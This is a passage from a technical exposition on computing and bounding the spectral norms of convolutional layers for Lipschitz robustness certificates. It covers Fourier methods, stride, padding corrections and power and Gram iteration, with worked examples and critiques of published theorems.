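K is a four-dimensional array with the filter's height and width on the first two axes and the channels on the other two. The first line pads the filter with zeros to the size of the image, then applies a two-dimensional Fourier transform for each pair of channels. The result has one small matrix for each of the n² frequencies. The second line returns the singular values of each matrix. The largest of these values is the layer's spectral norm, exact up to rounding.

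The program leaves the filter in the corner of the enlarged array instead of centring it, and NumPy's transform uses e^{−iθ} where the formulas above have e^{iθ}. Neither difference affects the singular values, because the first only multiplies each block by a number of magnitude 1 and the second only changes the order in which the frequencies appear. The order of the two channel axes does not matter either, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values.

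The deep-learning library PyTorch stores a filter's channel axes first, so the code must rearrange the axes before applying the transform. Otherwise, it transforms across channels instead of positions. If the image is smaller than the filter, the transform discards the weights that do not fit without warning, whereas a layer that wraps around would add them to other weights. Sedghi and colleagues tested their code by comparing its output with a decomposition of the full unrolled matrix, a check that anyone can repeat on a small image.

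### What it costs

For a layer with m input and m output channels on an n-by-n image, the program performs m² Fourier transforms, which take O(n² log n) operations each, and n² singular value decompositions, which take O(m³) each. The total is O(n²m²(m + log n)). Decomposing the full matrix, which has n²m rows, takes O(n⁶m³).

For 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image, n²m³ is about 270 million and n⁶m³ is about 280 trillion. The ratio is n⁴, or about a million, although the actual speed-up also depends on constants that this notation leaves out. The factor m + log n is 64 + 5 if the logarithm is to base 2, so the Fourier transforms account for about 7% of the count and the decompositions for the rest.

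Sedghi and colleagues generated random filters of various sizes and timed three methods: decomposing the full matrix, the NumPy program, and an equivalent TensorFlow program. With 3-by-3 filters on 16-by-16 images, the Fourier method was several orders of magnitude faster than decomposing the full matrix. With 11-by-11 filters on 64-by-64 images, the full-matrix method did not finish in a reasonable time. The NumPy program was faster than the TensorFlow program for small filters, but TensorFlow was much faster for large ones because a graphics processor can work on many frequencies at once.

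This parallelism can make the exact method faster than using the rearranged filter matrix of Yoshida and Miyato, even though that matrix has far fewer singular values. Sedghi and colleagues limited the singular values after every training step for 10,000 batches of CIFAR-10 images. This took 11,004 seconds with the exact values and 14,490 seconds with the rearranged matrix. They caution that this result comes from a single dataset.

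Computing the singular values still takes much more computation than running the layer, which takes about n²m²k² operations for a k-by-k filter. Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* that k² is usually much smaller than the number of channels, for example 9 against 64 for a layer with 3-by-3 filters and 64 channels. In their experiments, computing and limiting the singular values of every layer of a WideResNet with almost 17 million weights took 6.2 minutes. A certificate needs the norms only once, after training, so a few minutes hardly matter. During training the calculation is repeated many times, which has motivated faster methods that estimate only the largest singular value.

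Senderovich and colleagues instead reduce the computation by restricting the layer to three steps: a map that combines the m channels into r at every pixel, an ordinary convolution on r channels, and a map from r channels back to m. If the two outer maps are orthogonal, the whole layer has the same nonzero singular values as the convolution in the middle. Halving the number of channels this way reduces the computation for the decompositions by up to a factor of eight. On the WideResNet with r = 192, the calculation ran 4.1 times as fast, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.25%, compared with 95.27% for the unrestricted network under the same limit on singular values.

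Memory can be a tighter constraint than time. The program stores n²m² complex numbers at 16 bytes each. With 64 channels, that takes about 67 MB for a 32-by-32 image and 3.3 GB for a 224-by-224 image. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* compared ways to penalize large norms while training ResNet18, a common image classifier, and found that the Fourier method ran out of memory.

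Van Betteray and colleagues calculate each block directly from the filter, so a program doesn't have to store them all. A block is a sum of k² small matrices, one per filter position, each multiplied by a complex number. The program can decompose a block, discard it and continue with the next frequency. Van Betteray and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to save time, since the logarithm disappears and the running time becomes O(n²m³). For layers with many channels, the speedup is slight, because the decompositions take most of the time either way. Their count also treats k² as a constant, but for a 3-by-3 filter k² is 9, more than the logarithm it replaces on a 32-by-32 image. When only the largest singular value is needed, the smaller memory requirement seems the stronger reason to use the direct sum.

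Sedghi and colleagues applied the exact method to a published ResNet-v2 model and found the largest spectral norms near the input. Most of its convolutional layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more. In a 32-layer residual network that they trained on CIFAR-10, the convolutional layers had norms between 2.5 and 2.8. In a plain stack of ten such layers, the product of the norms would be at least 9,500, so even exact norms give tiny certified radii unless training keeps the norms small. These figures treat the convolutions as if they wrapped around at the edges of the input.

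### Stride

A layer with stride s keeps only every s-th output in each direction. Waves that differ on the full grid can agree at the remaining positions, an effect known in signal processing as aliasing. On four points, for example, a stride of 2 keeps positions 0 and 2, where both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) have the values (1, 1). A strided layer can therefore sum contributions from several input frequencies into one output frequency.

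If s divides n, the remaining positions are evenly spaced around the circle, and the waves fall into groups of s that agree on them. In one dimension, the frequencies in a group are θ, θ + 2π/s, θ + 4π/s and so on. The output amplitude is the sum of their separate contributions, but the scale changes as well. A wave has length √n on the full grid and only √(n/s) on the remaining points. The block for one output frequency is therefore

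(1/√s) · [F(θ), F(θ + 2π/s), …, F(θ + 2π(s − 1)/s)],

with s frequency blocks side by side. In two dimensions, s² blocks stand side by side and the factor is 1/s.

In the running example with a stride of 2, frequencies 0 and π form one group, with the block (−1, 3)/√2. A matrix with a single row has one singular value, the length of that row, which is √5 for this block. Frequencies π/2 and 3π/2 form the other group, with the block (1, 1)/√2 and singular value 1. So the spectral norm falls from 3 to √5, or about 2.236. The input (1, −2, 1, −2) attains this norm, since it has length √10 and the layer turns it into (5, 5), which has length √50.

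Dropping outputs can't make the output vector longer, so the stride-1 norm is always an upper bound on the norm of the strided layer. In two dimensions it is at most s times the true norm, because each stride-1 block appears, divided by s, inside a block of the strided layer. When s does not divide n, the stride-1 norm is still an upper bound, but the exact formula fails. For example, with five points and a stride of 2, the layer keeps positions 0, 2 and 4, and the step from 4 back to 0 covers only one position, so the rows of the matrix no longer follow a single repeating shift.

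Rearranging the input gives the same singular values without having to account for aliasing. In one dimension with stride 2, the even-numbered points form one channel and the odd-numbered points form another. In the running example, the input channels are (x₀, x₂) and (x₁, x₃), and the outputs are x₀ − x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₁ − x₃. Each output takes the value at its own position in the even channel and subtracts both values in the odd channel, so the layer is now an ordinary stride-1 layer with two input channels on two points. Its block is (1, −2) at frequency 0, with singular value √5, and (1, 0) at frequency π, with singular value 1.

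For images, the rearrangement cuts the input into s-by-s squares and gives each position within a square its own channel. A layer with c_in input channels becomes a stride-1 layer with s²c_in input channels on an image of width n/s, and a filter of width k becomes one of width k/s, rounded up. For example, the first layer of ResNet18 applies 7-by-7 filters to three channels with a stride of 2. Adding a row and a column of zeros to each filter makes its width divisible by 2, and the rearranged layer then applies 4-by-4 filters to 12 channels.

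Senderovich and colleagues used this idea to extend the theorem of Sedghi and colleagues to strided layers. They show that reordering the columns of the strided matrix, which leaves its singular values unchanged, turns it into the matrix of a stride-1 layer. Their program takes every s-th row and column of the enlarged filter, once for each of the s² starting positions, and transforms each piece separately. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* also applies this reordering to zero-padded layers, where it simplifies the layer but does not make the matrix circulant.

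The two papers disagree on the shape of the blocks. Senderovich and colleagues give it as c_in by s²c_out, but the extra channels come from the input, so each block must have c_out rows and s²c_in columns, as in the other paper. Using the wrong shape can make a bound unsound. Suppose a one-dimensional layer with stride 2 adds the even-numbered points of one input channel to the odd-numbered points of another. The correct block is the single row (1, 0, 0, 1), with spectral norm √2. With the channel roles exchanged, the same four numbers form a 2-by-2 identity matrix, whose norm is only 1. At stride 1, exchanging the channel axes only transposes the blocks, which leaves their singular values unchanged, so a test at stride 1 would not detect the mistake.

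### Grouped and dilated filters

*Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (Su, Byeon and Huang, 2021) describes strided, grouped and dilated layers by their frequency responses, to construct versions whose singular values all equal 1. The same descriptions give the singular values of any layer of these kinds.

A grouped layer divides its channels into G groups and connects each group of output channels to only one group of input channels. Each frequency block then has G smaller blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The layer's singular values are those of all the groups together, and its spectral norm is the largest of the groups' spectral norms. If every channel forms its own group, each small block is a single number whose magnitude is a singular value. Libraries usually store grouped filters without the zeros, so the two-line program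 would stack the small blocks on top of one another instead of placing them along a diagonal. The spectral norm it returns is never too low, but it can be too high by a factor of up to √G.

A dilated filter spaces its weights R places apart. Every displacement p in the Fourier sum becomes Rp, so the frequency response changes from F(θ) to F(Rθ). On an image of fixed size, this can alter the spectral norm, because the layer may no longer sample the frequency at which F is largest. On six points, the running example samples F at θ = π and has norm 3. With its weights two places apart, it samples F only at 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3, and its norm is 2. The dilated filter connects even-numbered points only to even-numbered points, and odd only to odd, so the layer amounts to two separate copies of the three-point layer.

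## Zero padding and other image borders

Most convolutional networks pad their images with zeros instead of wrapping them around, so the singular values computed with the Fourier transform are exact for a slightly different layer, one with circular padding. The two layers compute the same output wherever the filter lies entirely inside the image, but their differences along the border can raise or lower the spectral norm. A certificate for a zero-padded network therefore needs a proof that relates the circular layer's singular values to the zero-padded layer.

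### What zeros do to a wave

With circular padding on four points, the filter (−1, 1, −1) triples the wave (1, −1, 1, −1). With zero padding, the output is (2, −3, 3, −2). The two middle numbers still triple, but the end numbers only double because each has just one neighbour. The output is not a multiple of the input, so the wave is no longer an eigenvector.

For this filter, other waves take its place. Consider a sine wave that would reach zero exactly one place beyond each end of the image. The zeros that the layer adds there are the values the wave would have had anyway, so the layer only rescales it. On n points, the eigenvalues are

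1 − 2 cos(πj/(n + 1)) for j = 1, …, n.

The matrix is symmetric, so its singular values are the magnitudes of these eigenvalues. On four points, the largest is 1 + 2 cos(π/5), or about 2.618, compared with 3 for circular padding.

Zero-padded layers in general have no shared set of eigenvectors like the Fourier waves. Suppose one layer shifts its input one place to the right and another shifts it one place to the left, with zeros filling the gaps. Shifting right and then left erases the last number, while shifting left and then right erases the first. If a single basis diagonalized both layers, the order would make no difference. For most filters, there is therefore no simple formula for the zero-padded singular values, although an upper bound is still available.

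### A ceiling for both kinds of padding

Let M be the largest spectral norm that the frequency response F reaches at any frequency, including frequencies whose waves do not complete a whole number of cycles across the image. In the running example, M is 3, which F reaches at θ = π. The circular calculation samples F at only n frequencies per dimension, so the circular norm is at most M.

The zero-padded norm is also at most M. To prove this, place the image on a larger circle and fill the remaining places with zeros. If the layer adds p zeros on each side, n + p points are enough, because the same p zeros can serve both ends. Now run the circular layer on the larger circle and discard the outputs that the original layer does not compute. Adding zeros leaves the length of the input unchanged, the circular layer stretches it by at most its own norm, and discarding outputs cannot make the result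 longer. Writing T for the zero-padded matrix and C for the circular one, with the number of points as a subscript, we get

‖Tₙ‖ ≤ ‖Cₙ₊ₚ‖ ≤ M.

In other words, the zero-padded matrix is a submatrix of a larger circulant matrix. On five points, the running example has the matrix

```
 1  -1   0   0  -1
-1   1  -1   0   0
 0  -1   1  -1   0
 0   0  -1   1  -1
-1   0   0  -1   1
```

and deleting the last row and column leaves the zero-padded matrix on four points. The argument works the same way for images, where the circle grows in both directions, and for any number of channels.

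Yi proved the bound by M directly, writing each singular value of the zero-padded matrix as an integral over all frequencies and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the integral cannot exceed M. Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues independently derived the single-channel case in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2021) by extending known one-dimensional theorems about Toeplitz matrices.

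The zero-padded norm can't be far below M on a large image. A filter of odd width k reaches d = ⌊k/2⌋ pixels to each side. If the input is the wave that F amplifies most, the output is M times as large as the input wherever the filter lies entirely inside the image. In one dimension, this holds at n − 2d of the n positions, so the norm is at least M · √(1 − 2d/n). On an n-by-n image, the same argument gives at least M · (1 − 2d/n). The norm therefore approaches M as the image grows, and it never decreases because the matrix for a smaller image is a submatrix of the matrix for a larger one.

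In practice, the zero-padded norm is often much closer to M than this lower bound guarantees. For a 3-by-3 convolution with six channels on one side and one on the other, Araujo and colleagues measured a difference of 0.012 on images 50 pixels wide and less than 0.0004 on images 224 pixels wide. In the running example, the difference is 2 − 2 cos(π/(n + 1)), which also shrinks roughly as 1/n².

### When the circular norm is too low

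Since both norms lie below M, neither has to lie below the other. In the running example, they take turns:

| Points | Circular norm | Zero-padded norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.000 | 2.414 |
| 4 | 3.000 | 2.618 |
| 5 | 2.618 | 2.732 |
| 6 | 3.000 | 2.802 |
| 7 | 2.802 | 2.848 |
| 8 | 3.000 | 2.879 |

With an odd number of points, the circular calculation does not sample F at its peak, θ = π, and for this filter the circular norm is always too low. On three points, the zero-padded norm is 1 + √2.

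This shortfall is enough to produce a false certificate. Let T be the zero-padded matrix on three points:

```
 1  -1   0
-1   1  -1
 0  -1   1
```

The top left singular vector of T is u = (0.5, −0.707, 0.5). Suppose a classifier first applies T and then gives its two classes scores of (u·Tx)/√2 and −(u·Tx)/√2. The scoring step has spectral norm 1, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole classifier is ‖T‖, or 2.414.

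For the input x = (0.414, 0, 0.414), u·Tx equals 1. The margin M is then √2, so the margin formula M/(√2 · L) gives a certified radius of 1/L. Using the circular norm for L gives a radius of 0.5. Adding the perturbation (−0.225, 0.318, −0.225), which has length 0.45, changes the input to (0.189, 0.318, 0.189). This lowers u·Tx to about −0.09 and changes the predicted class. The perturbation is shorter than 0.5, so the certificate is false. The correct norm gives a radius of 0.414, and a perturbation of exactly that length in the same direction produces a tie.

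In two dimensions, the shortfall can be larger. Multiplying the running example's filter by itself gives this 3-by-3 filter:

```
 1  -1   1
-1   1  -1
 1  -1   1
```

Its norms are the squares of the one-dimensional ones. On a 3-by-3 image, the circular norm is 4 and the zero-padded norm is about 5.83. On a 7-by-7 image, they are 7.85 and 8.11, a difference of about 3%. The last convolutional layers of ResNet18 work on 7-by-7 images when the network processes a photograph 224 pixels wide.

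### Computing on a larger circle

Computing the circular norm at size n + p instead of n gives a sound bound for the zero-padded layer, by the same argument that proves the zero-padded norm is at most M. Here p is the number of zeros added on each side, or the larger number if opposite sides differ. For an odd, centred filter with the usual padding, p is ⌊k/2⌋. In the two-line NumPy program, only the size passed to the Fourier transform changes. A layer with 3-by-3 filters on a 32-by-32 image then needs 33² = 1,089 frequency blocks instead of 1,024, about 6% more. The bound also covers strided layers, because a stride only discards outputs.

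Any circle with at least n + p points gives a valid bound, but the smallest such circle does not always give the best one. For the running example on three points, a circle of four points gives a bound of 3, while a circle of five gives 2.618, closer to the true value of 2.414. One can therefore try a few sizes and keep the lowest bound. In the false certificate above, replacing 2 with 2.618 reduces the radius from 0.5 to 0.382, which is safe.

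In the running example, the zero-padded norm on four points is 2.618, and circular convolution on five points gives exactly the same value. For other filters and sizes, the circular norm can be higher than the zero-padded norm, but it never exceeds M.

### Correcting for missed frequencies

Another fix is to keep the original samples of F and multiply the largest by a factor that allows for any peak between them. This works because F cannot change arbitrarily fast. Each entry of F is a trigonometric polynomial, which is a weighted sum of waves e^{iθp}. Its degree is the largest displacement p in the sum, which is d for a centred filter.

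Araujo and colleagues take such a factor from work by Pfister and Bresler. If a two-dimensional trigonometric polynomial has degree d in each variable, and we sample it at S evenly spaced points per dimension, its true maximum magnitude is at most

1/(1 − α), where α = 2d/S,

times the largest sampled magnitude. S must be greater than 2d. For matrix-valued F, we can apply this to the single number v*F(θ, φ)w, where v* is the conjugate transpose of v, and v and w are fixed unit vectors chosen so that the number reaches M at the frequency where F peaks. At every other frequency, its magnitude is at most the spectral norm of the block, so the same factor works for blocks of any size.

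The exponent depends on the number of dimensions. If f(θ) is a one-dimensional polynomial, then f(θ)f(φ) is a two-dimensional one whose true and sampled maxima are the squares of those of f. The factor for one dimension is therefore (1 − α)^(−1/2), the square root of the factor above. Applying it to one dimension at a time gives (1 − α)^(−D/2) in D dimensions. For the running example on three points, α is 2/3 and the factor is √3, which raises the sampled value from 2 to 3.46, above M = 3.

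An older lemma by Marcel Riesz gives a smaller correction when there are at least four samples per unit of degree. If a real trigonometric polynomial of degree d reaches its largest absolute value at some frequency, then its absolute value at any distance h ≤ π/d from that frequency is at least cos(dh) times the maximum. The nearest of S evenly spaced samples is at most π/S away, which gives a correction factor of 1/cos(πd/S) per dimension, or its square for an image. Taking the real part of v*F(θ, φ)w extends the result to matrix-valued F.

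For 3-by-3 filters, with as many samples per dimension as the image has pixels, the two factors are:

| Image width | Pfister–Bresler | Riesz |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.400 | 1.232 |
| 14 | 1.167 | 1.052 |
| 28 | 1.077 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 1.067 | 1.010 |
| 56 | 1.037 | 1.003 |

The Riesz column also limits how far the uncorrected circular norm can fall below the zero-padded one. At a width of 32, the zero-padded norm is at most 1% higher. If twenty layers each had this maximum shortfall, the certified radius would be about 21% too large.

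The larger circle is always at least as tight as the correction, because it never gives more than M and the corrected value is never below M. It also usually takes little extra computation. The correction is more useful for saving computation on large images, since S does not have to match the image width. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 frequencies. For a 3-by-3 filter, sampling F at 32 points per dimension requires only 1,024 blocks, about 2% as many, and multiplying the result by 1.010 gives a valid bound at every image size.

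Araujo and colleagues use even fewer samples, taking S = 10 for 3-by-3 filters, which gives a Pfister–Bresler factor of 1.25. Finding the maximum is NP-hard in general, and they chose a grid search because it worked better in their setting than more sophisticated methods. Their printed algorithm returns the largest sampled value without the Pfister–Bresler factor, so anyone who uses it for a certificate must multiply the result by that factor.

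### A smaller factor through repeated squaring

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, combine the sampling correction with Gram iteration, a method that bounds a spectral norm from above by repeatedly multiplying a matrix by its own conjugate transpose. The correction then applies to a high power of the norm, and taking the root at the end makes the factor smaller. In their Theorem 6, the zero-padded norm is at most

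(1/(1 − α))^(1/2ᵗ), where α = 2ᵗ⌊k/2⌋/n,

times the bound that Gram iteration gives for the circular layer. Here t is the index of the iterate, with t = 1 for the original matrix. For k = 3, n = 32 and t = 3, α is 1/4 and the factor is 1.037.

The proof applies the Pfister–Bresler result to a polynomial of degree 2ᵗ⌊k/2⌋. That result defines α as twice the degree divided by the number of samples, but the theorem mistakenly leaves out the 2. With the correct α of 1/2, the factor in the example is 1.091.

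The smaller factor is still safe in this example because, by Riesz's lemma, 1.010 is enough. More generally, the factor in Theorem 6 is at least e^{d/n} for any t, where d = ⌊k/2⌋, and this exceeds the Riesz factor when n ≥ 11d. For 3-by-3 filters, the printed bound therefore holds on all images at least 11 pixels wide that meet the theorem's condition, n ≥ 2ᵗd + 1. On smaller images, using the full α or a larger circle is safer.

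The mistake matters more in a companion theorem, which bounds the circular norm on a large image using a smaller grid of n₀ frequencies per dimension. Delattre and colleagues use the same α with n₀ in place of n, which makes the theorem false as printed. Take the 3-by-3 filter of alternating 1s and −1s from above on a 4-by-4 image, with n₀ = 3 and t = 1. The largest sampled value is 4 and the factor is √3, so the theorem gives an upper bound of 6.93, but the true circular norm is 9.

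### What the average gap leaves out

The corrections above limit the error in the largest singular value. Yi studied all the singular values and proved that, as the image grows, the zero-padded layer's singular values become distributed like those of F over all frequencies. For example, if a single-channel F has magnitude above 2 at a tenth of all frequencies, then about a tenth of the layer's singular values on a large image exceed 2. This extends a classical theorem by Szegő for symmetric, single-channel Toeplitz matrices in one dimension.

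Yi also compared the two paddings on images of the same size. With both sets of singular values sorted, the sum of the differences grows at most in proportion to n, because the two matrices differ only in the rows for border pixels, and the number of those rows is proportional to n. There are n² positions, so the average difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Yi notes that a known theorem on symmetric matrices did not justify assuming such closeness in earlier papers, because the matrix of a convolution is generally not symmetric.

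A certificate depends on only one of these singular values, and an average reveals little about it. On five points, the running example has these values:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.618 | 2.618 | 1.000 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Zero-padded | 2.732 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.732 | 0.000 |

The average difference is 0.29. The largest singular values differ by only 0.11, but the circular one is too low.

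Yi remarks that his theorem alone does not rule out that the error in the largest singular value grows with n, because one singular value could account for the whole sum of differences. The bounds by M rule this out. On an n-by-n image, the circular norm can exceed the zero-padded norm by at most 2dM/n and fall short of it by at most M · sin²(πd/n). For a 3-by-3 filter at a width of 32, these limits are 6.3% and 1.0% of M. The shortfall is the unsafe error, and its limit shrinks faster, roughly with the square of the width.

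Yi proposes a way to estimate the zero-padded values more accurately. His program sorts the circular singular values, draws a curve through them and reads off new values at slightly shifted places. He tested it on layers with random weights and eight input and eight output channels, averaging over 100 layers for each setting. The errors in the largest singular value were:

| Filter | Circular, 10-by-10 image | Adjusted, 10-by-10 image | Circular, 20-by-20 image | Adjusted, 20-by-20 image |
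|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 5.6% | 0.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 5 by 5 | 16.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 7 by 7 | 31.4% | 8.7% | 8.4% | 1.5% |
| 9 by 9 | 51.9% | 11.3% | 13.7% | 3.0% |

These are absolute errors, so they do not show whether an estimate was too high or too low. The circular norm was probably too high for the widest filters, because with 9-by-9 filters on a 10-by-10 image, zero padding removes about 40% of the nonzero entries of the circular matrix.

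The adjusted values are more accurate, but they are not sound bounds. Yi proves that each singular value is within a constant divided by n of the ideal curve. However, the program only estimates that curve from samples, and the theorem does not give a value for the constant, so there is no known margin that would make the estimate safe.

### Gaps in trained networks

The differences are much smaller in a standard trained network than in the random layers with wide filters. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* lists both norms for all 20 convolutional layers of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They differ most in a layer where the norm is 17.60 with circular padding and 17.5 with zero padding, a difference of about 0.6%. The three layers with 1-by-1 filters need no padding, and their two norms agree. All differences above 0.02 occur in layers with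 512 output channels, which produce the smallest images. This fits the paper's tests on random filters, where the difference grew with filter size and shrank with image size.

The paper describes the circular values as always above the zero-padded reference, but its table contains an exception. One layer with 128 input and 128 output channels has a circular norm of 4.39 and a zero-padded norm of 4.41. The zero-padded figure comes from 100 steps of the power method, which approaches the true norm from below, so a more exact calculation would probably not remove the discrepancy. The shortfall is only about 0.5%, but it still matters in a proof. Another layer has a circular norm of 3.81 and a zero-padded norm of 3.82, a difference that could be due to rounding.

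The same paper compares bounds for whole networks. The bound based on circular norms was 1.47 times the one based on zero-padded norms for ResNet18, and 1.14 times for VGG16. Padding does not seem to explain the ResNet18 figure, since multiplying the differences in its individual layers accounts for only about 3%.

### Borders without zeros

For a layer without padding, the circular norm at size n is a sound bound without any correction, because the layer's matrix contains only some of the rows of the circulant matrix of that size. In the running example on four points, the two middle rows remain, and their norm is √5 (about 2.24), below the circular norm of 3.

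Padding with a fixed number other than zero, such as a mid-grey value, gives the layer the same norm as zero padding, because the fixed number cancels from the difference between two outputs, as a bias does.

Replicate padding is different because it repeats the nearest edge pixel, so the added values change with the image. Consider a filter that copies each number one place to the right. Its frequency response is e^{−iθ}, which has magnitude 1 at every frequency, so M is 1. On four points with replicate padding, its matrix is

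```
1  0  0  0
1  0  0  0
0  1  0  0
0  0  1  0
```

The input (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), so the norm is √2. A larger input does not reduce the norm, because the first pixel still appears twice in the output. For an image, a diagonal shift by one pixel copies a corner pixel to four places and has norm 2. A certificate that used M for this layer would give twice the radius that the layer's true norm supports.

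A sound bound follows from treating the padding as a separate layer. With p extra pixels on each side, a corner pixel appears (p + 1)² times in the padded image, and no other pixel appears more often. Padding can therefore lengthen a difference between two images by at most a factor of p + 1. What remains is a convolution without padding on an image of width n + 2p, so the whole layer has norm at most

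(p + 1) · ‖Cₙ₊₂ₚ‖ ≤ (p + 1) · M.

For 3-by-3 filters with the usual padding, the factor is 2, and the diagonal shift shows that no smaller factor works for every filter.

Reflection padding fills the border with a mirror image. NumPy's "symmetric" mode repeats the edge pixel, so (a, b, c) continues to the left as a, b, while its "reflect" mode skips the edge pixel and continues as b, c. Of the two, PyTorch's convolutional layers offer only "reflect". If the image is wider than 2p + 1 pixels, either mode copies a pixel to at most four places, so the padding factor is at most 2 for any filter width.

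If the padding repeats the edge pixel and the filter is symmetric, the singular values can again be calculated exactly, because the cosine transform (a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosines) diagonalizes the matrix. In one dimension, the eigenvectors are the waves cos(πj(r + ½)/n), where r is the position and j runs from 0 to n − 1. Each wave continues into its mirror image at both ends, so the layer only multiplies it by F(πj/n). These waves are perpendicular, so the singular values are the magnitudes |F(πj/n)|, and none exceeds M. The running example on four points has singular values 1, 0.414, 1 and 2.414. For images, the filter must be symmetric both horizontally and vertically, which learned filters usually are not.

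When the mirror image leaves out the edge pixel, the norm can exceed M even for a symmetric filter. On three points, the running example then has the matrix

```
 1  -2   0
-1   1  -1
 0  -2   1
```

It turns (1, −2, 1) into (5, −4, 5), which is about 3.32 times as long, although M is 3. The matrix's eigenvectors are still cosine waves, but they are not perpendicular, so its eigenvalues no longer give its singular values.

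## Iterative estimates of the largest singular value

A certificate requires only the largest singular value of each layer, but decomposing the frequency blocks computes all of them. Power iteration and Gram iteration estimate only the largest. Power iteration approaches it from below and Gram iteration from above, so only Gram iteration gives a sound upper bound.

### Power iteration on a layer

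Power iteration starts from a random image x. It runs the layer without its bias to get Wx, runs the transposed layer to get WᵀWx, and divides the result by its length to get the next x. It estimates the norm as ‖Wx‖/‖x‖. Each round multiplies the part of x along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ², so the direction with the largest singular value gradually dominates.

Take the frequency block from the earlier two-channel example, whose spectral norm is 3.180:

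```
3  -1
0   1
```

Starting from (0, 1), the estimates are 1.414, 3.101 and 3.179.

The program never stores W. At stride 1 with circular padding, or with the same number of zeros on every side, the transposed layer is another convolution, with the filters flipped in both directions and the input and output channels swapped. With a larger stride, the transposed layer first inserts zeros between the outputs. Deep-learning libraries provide this operation because training uses it to compute gradients.

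Power iteration therefore works on the layer as the network runs it, with its actual padding and stride. These can change the norm considerably. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* gives a norm of 8.2 for the first layer of ResNet18 with its stride of 2. The table in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* lists 15.91 for the same layer, apparently because it ignores the stride.

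The drawback is that each round takes more computation on larger images. For a layer with 3-by-3 filters and 64 input and output channels, one round takes about 76 million multiplications on a 32-by-32 image and 3.7 billion on a 224-by-224 image.

### Certificates based on power iteration

The estimate is measured on a single vector, so it can't exceed the norm, but it can stay far below it. On four points with circular padding, the filter (−1, 1, −1) turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (−1, −1, −1, −1). Power iteration from this start returns 1 in every round, although the norm is 3. A random start almost always has some component in the direction that attains the norm, but that component may be very small.

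The iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close. With zero padding on 32 points, the same filter has singular values of 2.991 and 2.964. Each round shrinks the second direction relative to the first by only 1.8%, so reducing it tenfold takes about 127 rounds. Such small gaps are common on large images, where the filter's response is almost the same at neighbouring frequencies. However, a mixture of directions with nearly equal singular values still gives nearly the right norm.

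*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* measured how far power iteration underestimates the largest singular value on 100 random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices. The estimate was 3.3% too low on average after 10 iterations, 0.14% after 100 and 0.0002% after 1,000. If ten layers each had the 10-iteration shortfall, the product of their norms would be 28% too low and the certified radius 39% too large. With 100 iterations per layer, the radius would be 1.4% too large.

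The paper's comparison of whole-network bounds used 100 rounds per layer. For ResNet34, the ratio between the exact circular bound and the power-iteration bound averaged 2.15, with a standard deviation of 0.35 over 100 runs. The paper attributes this variation to the power method. The radius a user calculates for a deep network can therefore depend noticeably on the random starting vectors.

A proven upper bound can come out below the true norm when it is computed with power iteration. Singla and Feizi proposed a bound based on the norms of four matrices made from the filter. For one ResNet18 layer with 1-by-1 filters, their formula equals the true norm of 2.05, but their paper reported 2.03 after 50 rounds of power iteration. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* reported 2.05 after 100 rounds.

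A network trained with power iteration can still have a valid certificate if a sound method recomputes the norms after training. Tobler and colleagues did this for two dense networks besides the digit classifier described earlier. Certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) was 83.65% at a radius of 0.25, within 0.05 percentage points of the unverified figure. On CIFAR-10, it was 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, 0.22 points below the unverified figure.

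Power iteration can also give an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability. Let x be a random unit vector with N entries, let a be its component along the top singular direction, and let y = (WᵀW)ᵗx. Since ‖y‖ ≥ |a| · σ₁²ᵗ,

σ₁ ≤ (‖y‖ / |a|)^(1/2t).

We don't know a, but for a uniformly random direction, |a| is below c/√N with probability at most 0.8c. For N = 65,536 and t = 100, multiplying ‖y‖^(1/200) by 1.101 gives a bound that fails with probability at most one in a million. The resulting certificate is probabilistic, as in randomized smoothing.

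### Gram iteration

Gram iteration works on the matrix itself instead of a vector. It sets W⁽¹⁾ = W and repeatedly computes

W⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ᵗ⁾* W⁽ᵗ⁾,

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The product W*W is called the Gram matrix of W. At any step, the estimate of the spectral norm is

‖W⁽ᵗ⁾‖_F^(1/2ᵗ⁻¹),

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared magnitudes of all entries.

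The proof that this is an upper bound takes two steps. Forming a Gram matrix squares every singular value, so the spectral norm of W⁽ᵗ⁾ is σ₁ raised to the power 2ᵗ⁻¹. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the sum of all its squared singular values, so it is at least the square of the largest. Hence

σ₁^(2ᵗ⁻¹) ≤ ‖W⁽ᵗ⁾‖_F,

and taking the root gives the bound.

For the block above, the first three iterates are

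```
3  -1         9  -3         90  -33
0   1        -3   2        -33   13
```

Their squared Frobenius norms are 11, 103 and 10,447, which give the estimates 11^(1/2) = 3.317, 103^(1/4) = 3.186 and 10,447^(1/8) = 3.180. The last exceeds the true norm by 0.000024.

Written in terms of singular values, the estimate is

(σ₁^(2ᵗ) + σ₂^(2ᵗ) + … + σₘ^(2ᵗ))^(1/2ᵗ).

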